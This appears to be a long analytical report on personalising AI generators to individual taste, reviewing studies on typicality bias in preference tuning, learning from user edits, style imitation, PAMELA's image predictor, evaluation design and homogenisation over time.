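Jiang and colleagues also gathered 25 human judgements for each of several hundred answers and pairs of answers. Reward models matched the average human rating less well where people disagreed and where answers were about equally good. Some of that drop is expected, because any score correlates less well with ratings that hardly differ. Even so, a generic score is least informative about choices that depend on personal taste, in writing as in images.

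### Why familiar writing wins

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the default voice to the people who compare outputs for developers. They argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the untuned model) + noise

The untuned model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so the probability it gives a response roughly measures how typical the response is. If α is above zero, raters reward typical text even when it is no better.

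To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to be rated more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one untuned model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

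This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear prose is probably also more predictable. The raters were also judging helpfulness, which matters less in a ghost story than in an answer to a tax question.

A small bias in the ratings can have a large effect after tuning. With the usual penalty β on distance from the untuned model, the best tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to

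(original probability)^γ × e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the first affects which is more likely. Suppose the untuned model is three times as likely to name a heroine Elara as Joan. The tuned model is then nine times as likely to choose Elara if γ is 2, and 243 times as likely if γ is 5. (The measured α doesn't give γ directly, because the researchers fitted it to the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.) This effect adds to the one described earlier, in which tuning turns a 60% majority into a near-unanimous one.

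Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the poems of one open model, Tulu 3, were at each stage of its training. The untuned model scored 45.4% out of a maximum of 100%. It scored 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on people's comparisons, so about 70% of the loss happened before the model had learned from any comparisons. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which example answers preserved variety and comparisons reduced it, so how much each stage reduces variety probably depends on the model and the task.

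### Getting more variety by asking for it

Tuning makes unusual responses less likely, but the model can still produce many of them. In Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for five responses with their probabilities and can require each probability to be below, say, 10%. The researchers argue that a model asked for one story will most typically give a typical story, but will give a spread of stories if asked for a distribution. With this method, the prompt "Without a goodbye" produced stories about an email from a friend who was moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

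The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, according to an automatic measure. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for many answers, or slightly worse. Its tests include simple questions with many valid answers, so its results don't contradict those for stories, where the probabilities seem to help.

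Rewording the request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one that casts the model as a poet known for startling imagery. With the best of these, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise reliably, so some of the measured variety may be the same ideas in different words.

More variety gives Ruth, or a model of her taste, something to choose from, which five stories about Elara would not. But variety alone doesn't identify which story she would like.

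### What readers choose and what they say they like

*LiteraryTaste* is a dataset of 60 readers' preferences. Chung and colleagues asked the readers how much they read, why, and in which genres, and how much they value qualities such as an original style or rich characters. These answers are the readers' stated preferences. The survey took place before the readers saw any passages, so that the passages could not influence their answers.

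The readers then chose between paired passages, which gave their revealed preferences. The passages came from old novels, modern fiction, poems, amateur stories on Reddit and stories by expert writers. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, a language model wrote one of the passages. Three people judged each pair.

The judges agreed only slightly, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.14 and a range of −0.02 to 0.38 across groups. Their stated preferences also differed widely, especially over genre. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so private taste can't be separated from noise in this dataset, whereas it could be in Hönekopp's face ratings.

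Predictions offer some indirect evidence. In this table, 50% is chance.

| What the predictor used | What it predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of the reader's choices, with a fine-tuned network | That reader's other choices | 75.8% |
| 90 of the reader's choices, with logistic regression | That reader's other choices | about 62% |
| A written profile made from the reader's choices | That reader's other choices | 61.4% |
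| Survey answers only, given to a language model | Choices of the reader who gave them | 61.4% |
| Survey answers, plus patterns learned from other readers | Choices of a new reader | 63.4% |
| Majority choices on other pairs, with a fine-tuned network | The majority of three readers | 67.7% |

Chung and colleagues highlight the 75.8% accuracy, but it is probably too high. They trained the network in ten rounds, tested it after each round on the same ten held-out pairs, and kept the best result. With ten independent rounds, random guessing would average about 74% by this procedure. The rounds were not independent, so selection must have raised the score by less than it would have in that case. The same selection affects their claim that 15 choices are enough for about 70% accuracy. Logistic regression gives a more reliable estimate because it fits a single set of weights without this selection.

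Each test set behind the 67.7% had 200 pairs, which left much less room for luck to inflate the score. The gap between 75.8% and 67.7% therefore doesn't show that one reader's taste is easier to predict than a majority's.

The survey-based method predicted a new reader's choices about as well as logistic regression trained on 90 of the reader's own choices, although Chung and colleagues conclude that stated preferences are of limited use. Much of the method's success may come from shared taste, because it starts with weights learned from other readers and adjusts them using the survey answers. Chung and colleagues report no version without the survey, so it is unclear how much the answers contribute. A short survey is still a quick way to start when each comparison takes a minute or more.

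As a group, the readers liked suspense and vivid sensory images and disliked repetition and fragmented sentences. They differed over dialogue, which one reader loved far more than anyone else did. Only six readers chose human-written passages more often than the language models' passages. The models' default voice may please people in a single 150-word sample but grow tiresome as its habits recur, such as naming characters Elara. A test with unrelated passages wouldn't reveal this.

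A reader's experience may also provide a starting guess about their taste, as it did for photographs. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a separate predictor to each reader, using measurable features of the texts, and then sorted readers into two groups by the features that mattered most to them. General readers mostly fell into one group, while literature students were spread across both, although the method had no information about anyone's background.

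### Learning a writer's style from edits

A tool that waits for Ruth to compare passages will learn slowly. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed learning from the corrections that people make anyway. Their method, CIPHER, repeats these steps:

1. A language model writes a draft, such as an email.
2. The user edits it until she is happy with it.
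3. The model compares the two versions and describes in words a preference that would explain the changes, such as "brief, with no small talk".
4. The system stores this description with the kind of task it came from.
5. For the next draft, the system retrieves descriptions from similar tasks and adds them to the prompt.

If the method works, the user has less to change each time. Storing the task matters because Ruth may want plenty of small talk in an email to her aunt but none in one to a plumber. The language model stays unchanged, and Ruth can read and correct the descriptions.

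CIPHER's output needed less editing than that of the alternatives, but GPT-4 simulated the user in these experiments. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested simpler versions of the idea with 30 people. Each person edited ten article summaries to suit either children or busy managers. For one group, the system used the person's five latest edits as examples. For another, it kept a running list of inferred preferences, and for a third, it learned nothing.

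Only the running list reduced editing over time, and just eight people used it. All eight seemed to have cut sentences and rewritten little. Gröner and Chiou also saw signs of fatigue, so they hesitate to call the method better. The task also tested whether the system could learn what suits an audience, which isn't quite the same as a writer's own style.

Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones. Summaries for children averaged 157 tokens when GPT-4o edited them and 88 when people did. A method tuned on simulated editors could therefore learn to write text nearly twice as long as people want.

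Less editing doesn't always mean the user likes the draft more. Participants rated how well each draft suited the audience, and these ratings correlated at only 0.37 with the similarity between the draft and the edited text. Gröner and Chiou describe an objection by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues that may explain part of this. A draft anchors the person editing it, and she stops once it is acceptable, even if she would have written something quite different. If Ruth leaves the default voice alone because she is tired, the tool may treat this as a preference for that voice.

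Ruth's own writing doesn't have this problem because she didn't start from a draft. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers a description of a person's preferences from samples of their writing. Ruth probably has years of sent emails she could provide, though they would be less useful for the ghost stories she would like to write than for more emails.

### Three edits with two explanations

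Suppose Ruth asks for a paragraph about closing a cabin for the winter and makes three edits.

| Draft | Ruth's version |
|---|---|
| The cabin stood dark against the pines, a quiet reminder of summers past. | The cabin stood dark against the pines. |
| She closed the shutters one by one, her heart heavy with goodbye. | She closed the shutters one by one. |
| Across the lake a loon called, like a voice from another life. | Across the lake a loon called. |

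A system might infer that Ruth dislikes sentimental writing, but she may simply like short sentences that stop after the main clause. Either preference would explain all three edits, so the system can't tell from them which is right, and thirty more edits of the same kind wouldn't help.

The theories predict different edits to other sentences. "She drained the pipes, emptied the mousetraps and hung the key on its nail behind the stove" is long but unsentimental, while "The lake was grieving" is short but sentimental. If the next draft contains both and Ruth cuts only the second, she probably objects to the sentiment. If she breaks up the first and keeps the second, length is the better explanation. The tool could also ask her whether the problem is sentiment or length.

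Perhaps neither theory describes her style. If the paragraph was for a note to the caretaker, she may have wanted it plain only for that reason, and her edits are part of the requirements for that one note.

Gröner and Chiou found that a system's actual inferences can be vaguer than either theory. Their system correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record the lengths, and later summaries were no shorter. Its notes also included very little about which parts people had removed or why. A more useful note would keep the deleted words and list both explanations until another edit rules one out.

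### Imitating a writer

Studies seem to disagree about whether language models can imitate a particular writer. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested how well models could imitate more than 400 everyday authors. Each model received a few samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to say, but no description of the style. The models partly succeeded with news and email, which follow conventions, but struggled with the informal writing in blogs and forums.

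Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) got much better results with professional authors in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Readers compared passages without knowing whether a language model or an expert human writer had produced them. When the model had only a prompt with examples, the 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing preferred the human writers' passages. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, these readers preferred the model's passages. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the fine-tuned model.

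| | Closeness to the author's style | Quality of the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Readers trained in creative writing | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers with a college education | 16.65 | 5.42 |

The two studies differ most obviously in the amount of evidence. A few blog posts may not contain enough examples of how someone ends a paragraph or makes a joke, while a novelist's complete works contain thousands.

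The method also matters, because prompting leaves in place the habits that the model learned in preference tuning, while fine-tuning can change them. Chakrabarty and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation. They attribute the reversal to fine-tuning, which removed detectable quirks of AI writing such as frequent clichés. Prompting had also failed with the expert readers when the target was a professional author, so obscurity can't be the only reason it fails for everyday authors.

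The studies also set different standards. In the first, a model has to sound like one particular blogger, while in the second, readers have to prefer its writing to a human imitator's. Removing clichés could help a model meet the second standard even if its imitation were only moderately good. Neither result shows that the imitated writers would accept the text as their own.

If Omar has published four novels, fine-tuning a model on them is worth trying for fiction, and it avoids most of the problems of imitating another living artist because the style is his own. If he has only a few dozen emails, a prompt with examples from the same kind of task is more realistic, and he should expect to edit the results. The tool can't learn what he likes to read at bedtime from his own writing, however much of it he has.

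### Music

A song generator such as Suno turns a written request into a recording. None of the experiments above involved music, so their percentages don't show how well such a generator could learn one listener's taste. But the practical problems are similar. Comparing forty pairs of three-minute songs takes four hours. Using 20-second clips cuts this to under half an hour, but a clip doesn't show how a song builds, just as a 150-word passage doesn't show the plot. A first hearing may also mislead, because people often come to like a song as it becomes familiar.

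Most listeners can't correct a song the way Ruth corrects a paragraph. She can rewrite a line of the lyrics, but unless she is a musician, she can't fix the bass line and may not know that it's what bothers her. A music tool would therefore depend more on comparisons, reference songs, and records of what she skips or replays. Like a writing tool, it would have to distinguish what she enjoys from what she wants to make, since someone who mostly listens to choral music may want help with a punk song.

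A company's claim that its generator adapts to a listener is unproven until listeners have tested it. Ruth could use the test suggested earlier for Midjourney: generate one song with her profile and one with a stranger's, then listen to both without knowing which is which.

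## Testing whether the output fits the person

Comparing a personalised tool with the ordinary generator can't show that the tool fits one person. Suppose Ruth prefers pictures from her personalised tool to the ordinary generator's 70 times in 100. The tool may have learned that she likes grain and dim light, or it may only have learned to avoid crooked horizons and misshapen roofs. Either would explain her choices, but in the second case Omar would pick the tool's pictures just as often.

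### Separating personal fit from general quality

A better test compares Ruth's picture with one the same method made for Omar from the same prompt. Any improvement that the method makes for everyone will then appear in both pictures. ViPer's second test worked this way, and people ranked their own picture first among eight 65.4% of the time. That is equivalent to winning about 93% of one-to-one comparisons, according to an eight-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula. However, the participants had described their likes in writing, so some may have recognised their own requests.

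The method pushed Omar's picture toward his taste and perhaps away from Ruth's, so it isn't a neutral comparison. The test should include a third picture, made by the same method for the average user. If Ruth's picture beats Omar's but not the third, a generic tool would serve her just as well.

A developer can also test a personal reward model before making any pictures, using pairs on which people disagree. If 90 people in 100 prefer picture A, a generic model that predicts A for everyone is right 90% of the time without any information about individuals. On a pair that splits people evenly, the same model is right half the time. When the split is 60 to 40, the developer can give both sides equal weight, so that any generic model still scores 50%.

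For text, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) holds quality roughly constant in another way. A language model writes one response to follow a user's criteria and another to avoid them, though the second may be just as fluent. The test works only as well as the written criteria describe the user.

The judging should also be blind, since someone who has spent an hour training a tool may want it to succeed. Delaying the judging by a few weeks gives Ruth time to forget what she told the tool and makes her less likely to pick a picture for its novelty.

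### Her own repeated choices as a ceiling

People don't repeat their own judgements perfectly. *Beautiful secrets* (2022), a paper on using image preferences to verify people's identity, summarises studies in which a person's two rounds of judgements typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. In one of these studies, individual correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.90. A wrong prediction for someone at the bottom of that range is only weak evidence against the model.

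The ceiling on a model's accuracy can be higher than the repeat rate. Suppose Ruth makes the same choice again in 80% of pairs. If she picks the picture she prefers with the same probability p every time, her two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.8 when p is about 0.89. A perfect model of her taste would then predict 89% of her choices. If she is certain about 60% of the pairs and chooses at random for the rest, her choices also match 80% of the time, but a perfect model would predict only 80% of them. Her ceiling lies somewhere between 80% and 89%.

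This arithmetic affects the suggestion, in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. Thirty people each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, answered a language model's questions about their taste, and rated 45 of the photographs again more than two weeks later. The system's predictions for those 45 differed from the original ratings by about 0.55 points on average, less than the participants' second ratings did.

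But a second rating adds its own random error, which a prediction can avoid. If both rounds of ratings are equally noisy and the noise follows a bell curve, the average gap between them is about 1.4 times the average error of a perfect predictor. A system can therefore predict a person's ratings better than their own retest does and still be well short of the best possible accuracy.

### PAMELA's ratings and predictor

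PAMELA shows how these tests can change how we interpret a result. Maerten and colleagues used Flux 2 and Nano Banana to generate the dataset's 5,077 images, of which 1,977 were art and 3,100 were photographic. About 200 people supplied roughly 70,000 ratings on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". About 15 people rated each image, so the dataset records where raters disagreed.

The predictor estimates the rating a particular person would give an image. A small network combines numerical summaries of the image and prompt, a description of the image's style and content, the person's demographic details, and a list of numbers learned for that person. Maerten and colleagues trained the predictor on PAMELA and on two existing sets of ratings, one of artworks and one of photographs.

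A new user has no learned list, so the predictor builds one from other people's lists. It summarises 15 images the user has rated, giving more weight to those she rated highly. It then finds the five most similar people in the training data and mixes their lists, giving the most weight to the closest match.

The main test used 27 new people's ratings of 914 new images. Given two images rated by the same person, the predictor put them in the right order 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, the generic reward model that did badly on requests for unconventional pictures. The predictor's rank correlation with a user's ratings was 0.45, compared with 0.40 for HPSv3.

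### What the two-point lead measures

PAMELA's two-point lead over HPSv3 may not come from personalisation. Unlike HPSv3, PAMELA's predictor was trained on ratings from the same platform as the test ratings, for images from the same two generators. A generic model trained on that data might have gained the two points as well.

Maerten and colleagues came close to testing this when they removed the personal list from their own predictor. These figures are averages over all three datasets, so they are higher than those above.

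| Version of the predictor | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| With the personal list | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without the personal list | 71.2% | 71.9% |

The list raised scores by about two points for people in the training data but lowered them by more than one point for new people. The version without the list still used demographic details, so it wasn't entirely generic. For new users, a mix of similar people's lists was evidently a poor substitute for a list of their own.

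The 66.3% is also the best result from several settings that Maerten and colleagues compared on the test set itself. With five similar people and ten rated images from each new user, accuracy was 63.8%, slightly below HPSv3. With 25 images, it was 65.1%. More rated images should normally improve accuracy, so the peak at 15 images may be partly luck.

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) made a cleaner comparison by changing only whether the model used information about the individual. Higashi trained population and personal models on the same data and tested them on people left out of training. With 20 ratings from each new person, the personal model raised the correlation between predictions and that person's remaining ratings by 0.033 for attractive faces and 0.092 for artworks. With 100 ratings, the gain for artworks rose to 0.123. Personal information can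 therefore improve predictions for new users, particularly for art, although the PAMELA comparison doesn't establish that it did so there.

### Disagreements and near-ties in PAMELA

On pairs of images where users disagreed, PAMELA's predictor was right 61.4% of the time for known users and 55.2% for new ones. Random guessing would score 50%, as Maerten and colleagues say, but a generic model, which makes the same prediction for every user, can score higher if the test counts every judgement. If ten people prefer one image and three prefer the other, a model that always picks the majority's choice is right for ten of the thirteen. Maerten and colleagues don't describe balancing the two sides, and they don't report a generic model's score on these pairs. The 61.4% is good evidence of personal prediction only if a generic model scores clearly lower, and the 55.2% only if it scores lower still.

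Near-ties lower every model's score. If Ruth puts the slider at 71 for one picture and 70 for another, she hardly has a preference, but the test still counts only one answer as right. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with small gaps between a user's ratings, their predictor's accuracy rose to nearly 80%, and its lead over HPSv3 widened slightly. HPSv3 improved too, because pairs with large gaps often contain one picture that most people would rate lower. Most of the rise therefore doesn't reflect better prediction of personal taste.

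*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found near-ties in 14.2% of the comparisons it analysed in Pick-a-Pic. A near-tie in a crowd's votes can mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that half strongly prefer one picture and half the other. A developer who throws out every pair with an even vote will lose the pairs that divide people, which are the best test of a personal model. It is safer to let each person answer "no preference" and count that as half a win for each picture.

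### How much of the gain was personal

Maerten and colleagues also tested whether their predictor could help produce pictures that people liked. For each of six users, a language model proposed variations on a prompt, Flux 2 made the pictures, and the predictor's score for that user determined which wording was kept. The researchers did the same with HPSv3 and with Q-Align, another generic scorer. Participants then made 7,650 comparisons across 18 prompts without knowing how each picture was made.

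The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and reported the scores on the Elo scale, which chess uses. On the usual version of that scale, the chance that one picture beats another is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the first picture's score minus the second's. The viewer's own pictures scored 1065.

| Picture | Score | How often the viewer's own picture beats it |
|---|---|---|
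| Tuned to another user | 1038 | 54% |
| Not tuned | 1016 | 57% |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 65% |
| Tuned with Q-Align | 922 | 69% |

Tuning with either generic scorer made pictures worse than no tuning at all, a sign of over-optimisation. Both scorers are therefore easy to beat, and the 65% and 69% figures sound more impressive than they are.

Pictures tuned to the viewer gained 49 points over untuned ones. Pictures tuned to someone else gained 22, so the other 27 points, or 55% of the gain, depended on whose taste the tool was following. In practice, a 54% win rate is a small advantage. It would arise if personal fit decided 8 comparisons in 100 and viewers chose at random in the other 92.

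Even the 27 points may overstate what Ruth would gain over a good generic tool. Suppose tuning improves pictures by 30 points for everyone, but following Omar's taste makes them 8 points worse for Ruth. For her, his pictures would be 22 points better than the untuned ones, as in the study. Her own would be 27 points better than his, but only 19 points better than pictures tuned for the average user. The study did not include pictures tuned for the average user, though the researchers could have made them, because PAMELA's predictor can score images without a user.

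Only six users were targets, and all six were in the predictor's training data, so the study doesn't show what would happen for a new user with 15 ratings. Thousands of comparisons make the scores precise for these six, but if the predictor suited one of them unusually well, that person could account for much of the 27 points.

Part of the personal gain may also come from subject matter. The language model had instructions to keep the content of each prompt, but when it rewrote a prompt about houseplants on a concrete wall, it moved the plants to a misty forest for one user and to a city street for another. A viewer who chose the forest may simply like forests. Maerten and colleagues repeated the search and got similar elements each time, which shows that the predictor's scores are consistent but does not rule this out.

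### When the average hides who loses

Goree and colleagues described the underlying problem in *Correct for Whom?*, three years before PAMELA. They contrasted two views of average aesthetic scores. The first, which they traced to Kant, treats the average as an impartial judgement and holds that individuals depart from it because of their interests. On this view, the average should fit everyone about equally well, and the departures should be predictable. The second comes from feminist philosophers, who argue that supposedly universal standards reflect the values of the people who set them. On this view, the average should fit some people better than others, for reasons that a few measured features won't capture.

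Goree and colleagues concluded that their results favoured the second view. Demographic details, visual attributes and image content together explained only about 2.3% of the variation in whether a participant's choice matched the average scores.

The range of accuracies reported earlier, from under 29% to 57.5% across the 165 participants, is not by itself evidence that the scores fit some people better than others. Each accuracy rests on only 80 pairs. If the scores fitted everyone equally well, at the overall average of 42.7%, chance alone would spread 165 such results from about 28% to about 57%.

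Personalising the predictions helped some people and harmed others, which the average alone would not have shown. The researchers adjusted an existing model to each participant using 20 pairs, then tested it on that participant's other 80. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the standard deviation across people doubled from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points, too large a spread to be explained by chance, which would produce about 5.5.

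The method dates from 2017, and newer ones may do less harm. The result is still a good reason to report accuracy for each person, and to give each person enough test pairs to make that figure reliable.

Goree and colleagues advise against judging personal models on benchmark datasets, because a model that accounts for the differences within one group may fail on another. They recommend user studies of specific populations instead. Higashi's results support this advice. In one group, 28% of people had preferences between abstract and figurative art that were opposite to the population's, but far fewer did in another group that judged the same artworks.

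### Outsiders and models as judges

Recruiting real users is slow and expensive, so many researchers ask other people to judge on the users' behalf. To test Premier, Wang and colleagues showed experts six pictures each user had liked and asked them to judge for that user. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gave outsiders a description of a user's likes and dislikes, then asked which edited picture that user would prefer and, separately, which was more appealing. Asking both questions helps separate fit from quality, but the first answer is only an outsider's guess. The paper also describes a study in which participants supplied their own likes and dislikes.

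In *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (2026), annotators rated how closely new images resembled a gallery of ten images representing a user, and were told to ignore quality and their own preferences. These ratings measure resemblance, but Ruth may not want another picture like her last ten.

Other people are not very good at guessing which output a person will prefer. In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), human experts predicted users' choices with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for a random baseline. The experts didn't know what the users had in mind. Half credit for some ties raised both figures.

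More information may not fix this. Abe and colleagues' participants also tried to predict each other's ratings, after studying 255 of the other person's ratings and a summary of that person's interview. On average, their predictions were less accurate than the mean rating from everyone else, and their errors were biased toward their own taste.

Language models make cheaper judges, but researchers often check them against people other than the user. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its model judge agreed with the majority of its human annotators in 90% of cases. The nine annotators were computer science students who read a user's profile, so the figure measures how often the model agreed with the students' reading, and both could be wrong about the user.

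Studies that compare models' judgments with those of the people themselves are less encouraging. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found low and inconsistent agreement between language models and the people they were judging for. Agreement rose above 80% on two-option questions where the model's stated certainty was high, so a model might still be able to judge the easy cases.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested a personalised tool that writes research reports. The tool did well with simulated users and model judges, but in interviews, 21 real users found nine kinds of flaw that the automatic measures had missed. Model judges asked to predict the users' satisfaction never did better than always guessing the most common answer. The study covered research reports, not pictures, but testing without real users is widespread in personalisation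 research. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a major language-processing conference in 2025, Balepur and colleagues found only two that ran studies with real end users.

For visual work, *TASTE* (2026) compared automatic judges with the majority choice of five designers on pairs of generated graphic designs. The LAION aesthetic predictor agreed with the designers 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Vision-language models sometimes changed their choice when the order of the pictures changed, and even their consistent choices matched the designers' only 55% to 66% of the time. Yet *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) measures quality with the LAION predictor and fit to the user with a model judge. The 63.0% win rate that Bai and colleagues report for PAT also comes from a model judge, so users still need to confirm it.

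Even users' own impressions of the fit should be treated with caution. Abe and colleagues showed participants how several predictors ranked nine images and asked which ranking came closest to their own taste. The participants' preferences put the predictors in a different order than measured error did, perhaps because a few memorable images swayed their choices. So asking Ruth "Does this tool understand you?" doesn't replace recording which pictures she picks.

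### A test plan for a small team

A small team could run the following test with 24 participants, recruited from the people who will use the tool.

1. In the first session, each participant compares 200 pairs of pictures on varied subjects and may answer "no preference". Fifty of the pairs are the same for everyone, and the team keeps these out of training.
2. The team fits each personal model on the other 150 pairs and predicts the 50 common ones. It counts only pairs on which participants disagreed and gives both sides equal weight. If accuracy is no better than 50%, the team stops and works on the model.
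3. If the model passes, the team writes 60 new prompts and makes one picture per prompt for each participant and one for the average user. For 30 of the prompts, it also makes an untuned picture.
4. At least two weeks after the first session, each participant compares 190 unlabelled pairs in random order. In 60 pairs, the participant's own picture is next to one for a randomly chosen other participant. In another 60, it is next to the one for the average user, and in 30, next to the untuned one. The remaining 40 pairs are repeats from the common set, for estimating the ceiling.

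At five seconds a pair, each session takes about 17 minutes.

The number of participants matters as much as the number of pairs, because the team can learn little about Omar from 60 choices by Ruth. If people's true win rates differ with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, this plan would estimate the average win rate with a margin of error of about 4 points. The team would detect a true average of 56% about four times in five. To have the same chance of detecting 54%, the rate in PAMELA, they would need about 52 people.

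The team should write down what counts as failure before the second session. Personalisation has failed if pictures tuned to the participant win 54% or less of the time against either pictures tuned to other participants or pictures tuned to the average user. A small benefit might still exist, but the team would have no good evidence of it. If personalisation fails but the participants' tuned pictures still beat untuned ones 65% of the time, the method has improved pictures for everyone, and the team can offer the average version without collecting anyone's preferences.

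The team should also look at each participant's result. If the pictures made for one participant win 22 or fewer of their 60 comparisons with pictures made for others, personalisation has probably made that person's pictures worse, since luck alone would produce a result that low only about once in 40 cases. Three or more such participants among the 24 would count as a failure even if the average passed.

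## Keeping a personalised tool from drifting or narrowing

A test measures how well a tool fits Ruth on one day, but she may use it for years. Over time she can slide toward the default, first in what she accepts and then perhaps in what she likes. The tool can also hold her to choices she made in her first week, so that she keeps getting grainy cabins long after she has tired of them. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. For example, applying Ruth's profile more strongly keeps her away from the default but ties her more closely to her past choices.

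### Why people settle for the default

A user can come to accept output closer to the tool's default even if her taste hasn't changed. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model a user who weighs the effort of conveying a preference against the loss from accepting something more typical. They reduce taste to one number, such as how much polish a person likes. They assume that people's preferences follow a bell curve, with the tool's default in the middle. The model has four steps.

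1. Ruth decides how precisely to convey what she wants. Her message is her true preference plus a random error, and more effort makes the error smaller.
2. The tool averages her message with the default, giving her message the weight V/(V + E). V is the variance of people's preferences and E is the variance of the error. A vague message therefore counts for little, as a few judgements do under pooling.
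3. Ruth bears two costs. The mismatch is the squared distance between the output and her preference. The effort is λ × ½ ln(1 + V/E), where λ sets how much effort matters to her, and it grows without limit as her message becomes exact.
4. She chooses the precision with the lowest total cost, or does the work by hand if that costs less.

With V and λ both set to 1, the formulas give these results. Distances are in standard deviations of people's taste.

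| Her distance from the default | How far the average output moves toward her taste | Mismatch | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

The 61% of people within about 0.87 of the default do best by explaining nothing. Those just inside this limit get the worst mismatch, because their preference is real but not strong enough to be worth explaining. People with more unusual taste work harder and get closer to what they want. If doing the job by hand takes 1.2 units of effort, the person at a distance of 3 will stop using the tool. Few people can paint the cabin they have in mind, though, and Castro and colleagues count image generation among the tasks most exposed to this problem.

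On average, people who use the tool get something closer to the default than they would have made alone. When everyone uses it, their outputs become homogenised, varying less than their tastes do. This happens even with a good generator, since the tool in the model is given the exact distribution of tastes.

Making preferences easier to convey helps, but only gradually. Halving λ lowers the share of people who accept the default from 61% to about 54%, and cutting it to a tenth lowers the share to about 34%. A taste profile is one way to lower λ, since Ruth can explain once that she likes grain instead of repeating it in every prompt.

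In practice, a tool's default may not match the middle of its users' tastes. Castro and colleagues show that a small shift in the default hardly changes average satisfaction, because it brings the default closer to the tastes of nearly half of users and further from those of the rest. The shift still changes what people produce, and a developer who tracks only satisfaction scores could miss that change.

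### Training the next version on the results

If a developer trains the next version of the tool on what people made with this one, the new version will underestimate how much tastes vary, because those outputs vary less than people's tastes do. It will then give the same message less weight. Ruth's message, with an error variance of 1, used to count for half of the result. If the tool's estimate of V falls from 1 to 0.25, her message counts for a fifth. To get back to half, she has to cut her error variance to 0.25, which raises her effort from 0.35 to 0.80. Some users will decide that the extra effort isn't worth it and accept the default, and the version after that will be narrower still. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenisation "death spiral".

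How the spiral ends depends on the people with the most unusual taste. If everyone's taste lies within some fixed distance of the average, all outputs become identical after a finite number of versions. If there are always a few people further out, some of them will keep explaining what they want, and outputs never become fully identical in finite time, though their variety may still shrink toward zero. Castro and colleagues believe the spiral occurs when tastes follow a bell curve, but have not proved it. In their simulations, outputs also gathered around a few points away from the centre, so the population might end up with several house styles.

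The spiral rests on the assumptions that everyone uses the tool and that the developer trains on all its output. Krea's team was already countering the spiral by keeping AI-generated images out of an early stage of training.

### When taste itself moves

Castro and colleagues assume that people's tastes stay fixed, but they note that the problem could get worse if the tool shapes those tastes. Guo and colleagues call this possibility, in which the user adapts to the model, reversed alignment. Their conference poster divides it into two loops. In the private loop, someone asks for blur, decay or grief, gets a glossy picture, learns to see gloss as good output, and adjusts. In the public loop, polished pictures fill people's feeds until audiences see them as normal, and those audiences then supply the preference data for the next model.

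The private loop could affect Ruth in two ways. She might stop asking for grain because asking doesn't work, while still liking it just as much, or she might come to like gloss. Only the second is a change of taste. Guo and colleagues tested models and did not follow users, so their experiments can't detect either change.

Psychologists have studied whether exposure changes liking, though mostly without generative AI. Robert Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) found that people rated invented words, unfamiliar characters and photographs of faces more favourably after seeing them more often. James Cutting (2003) showed Impressionist paintings briefly and without comment during a university course. Students usually prefer the paintings that books reproduce most often, but that preference disappeared in a class that had seen the less reproduced ones more frequently.

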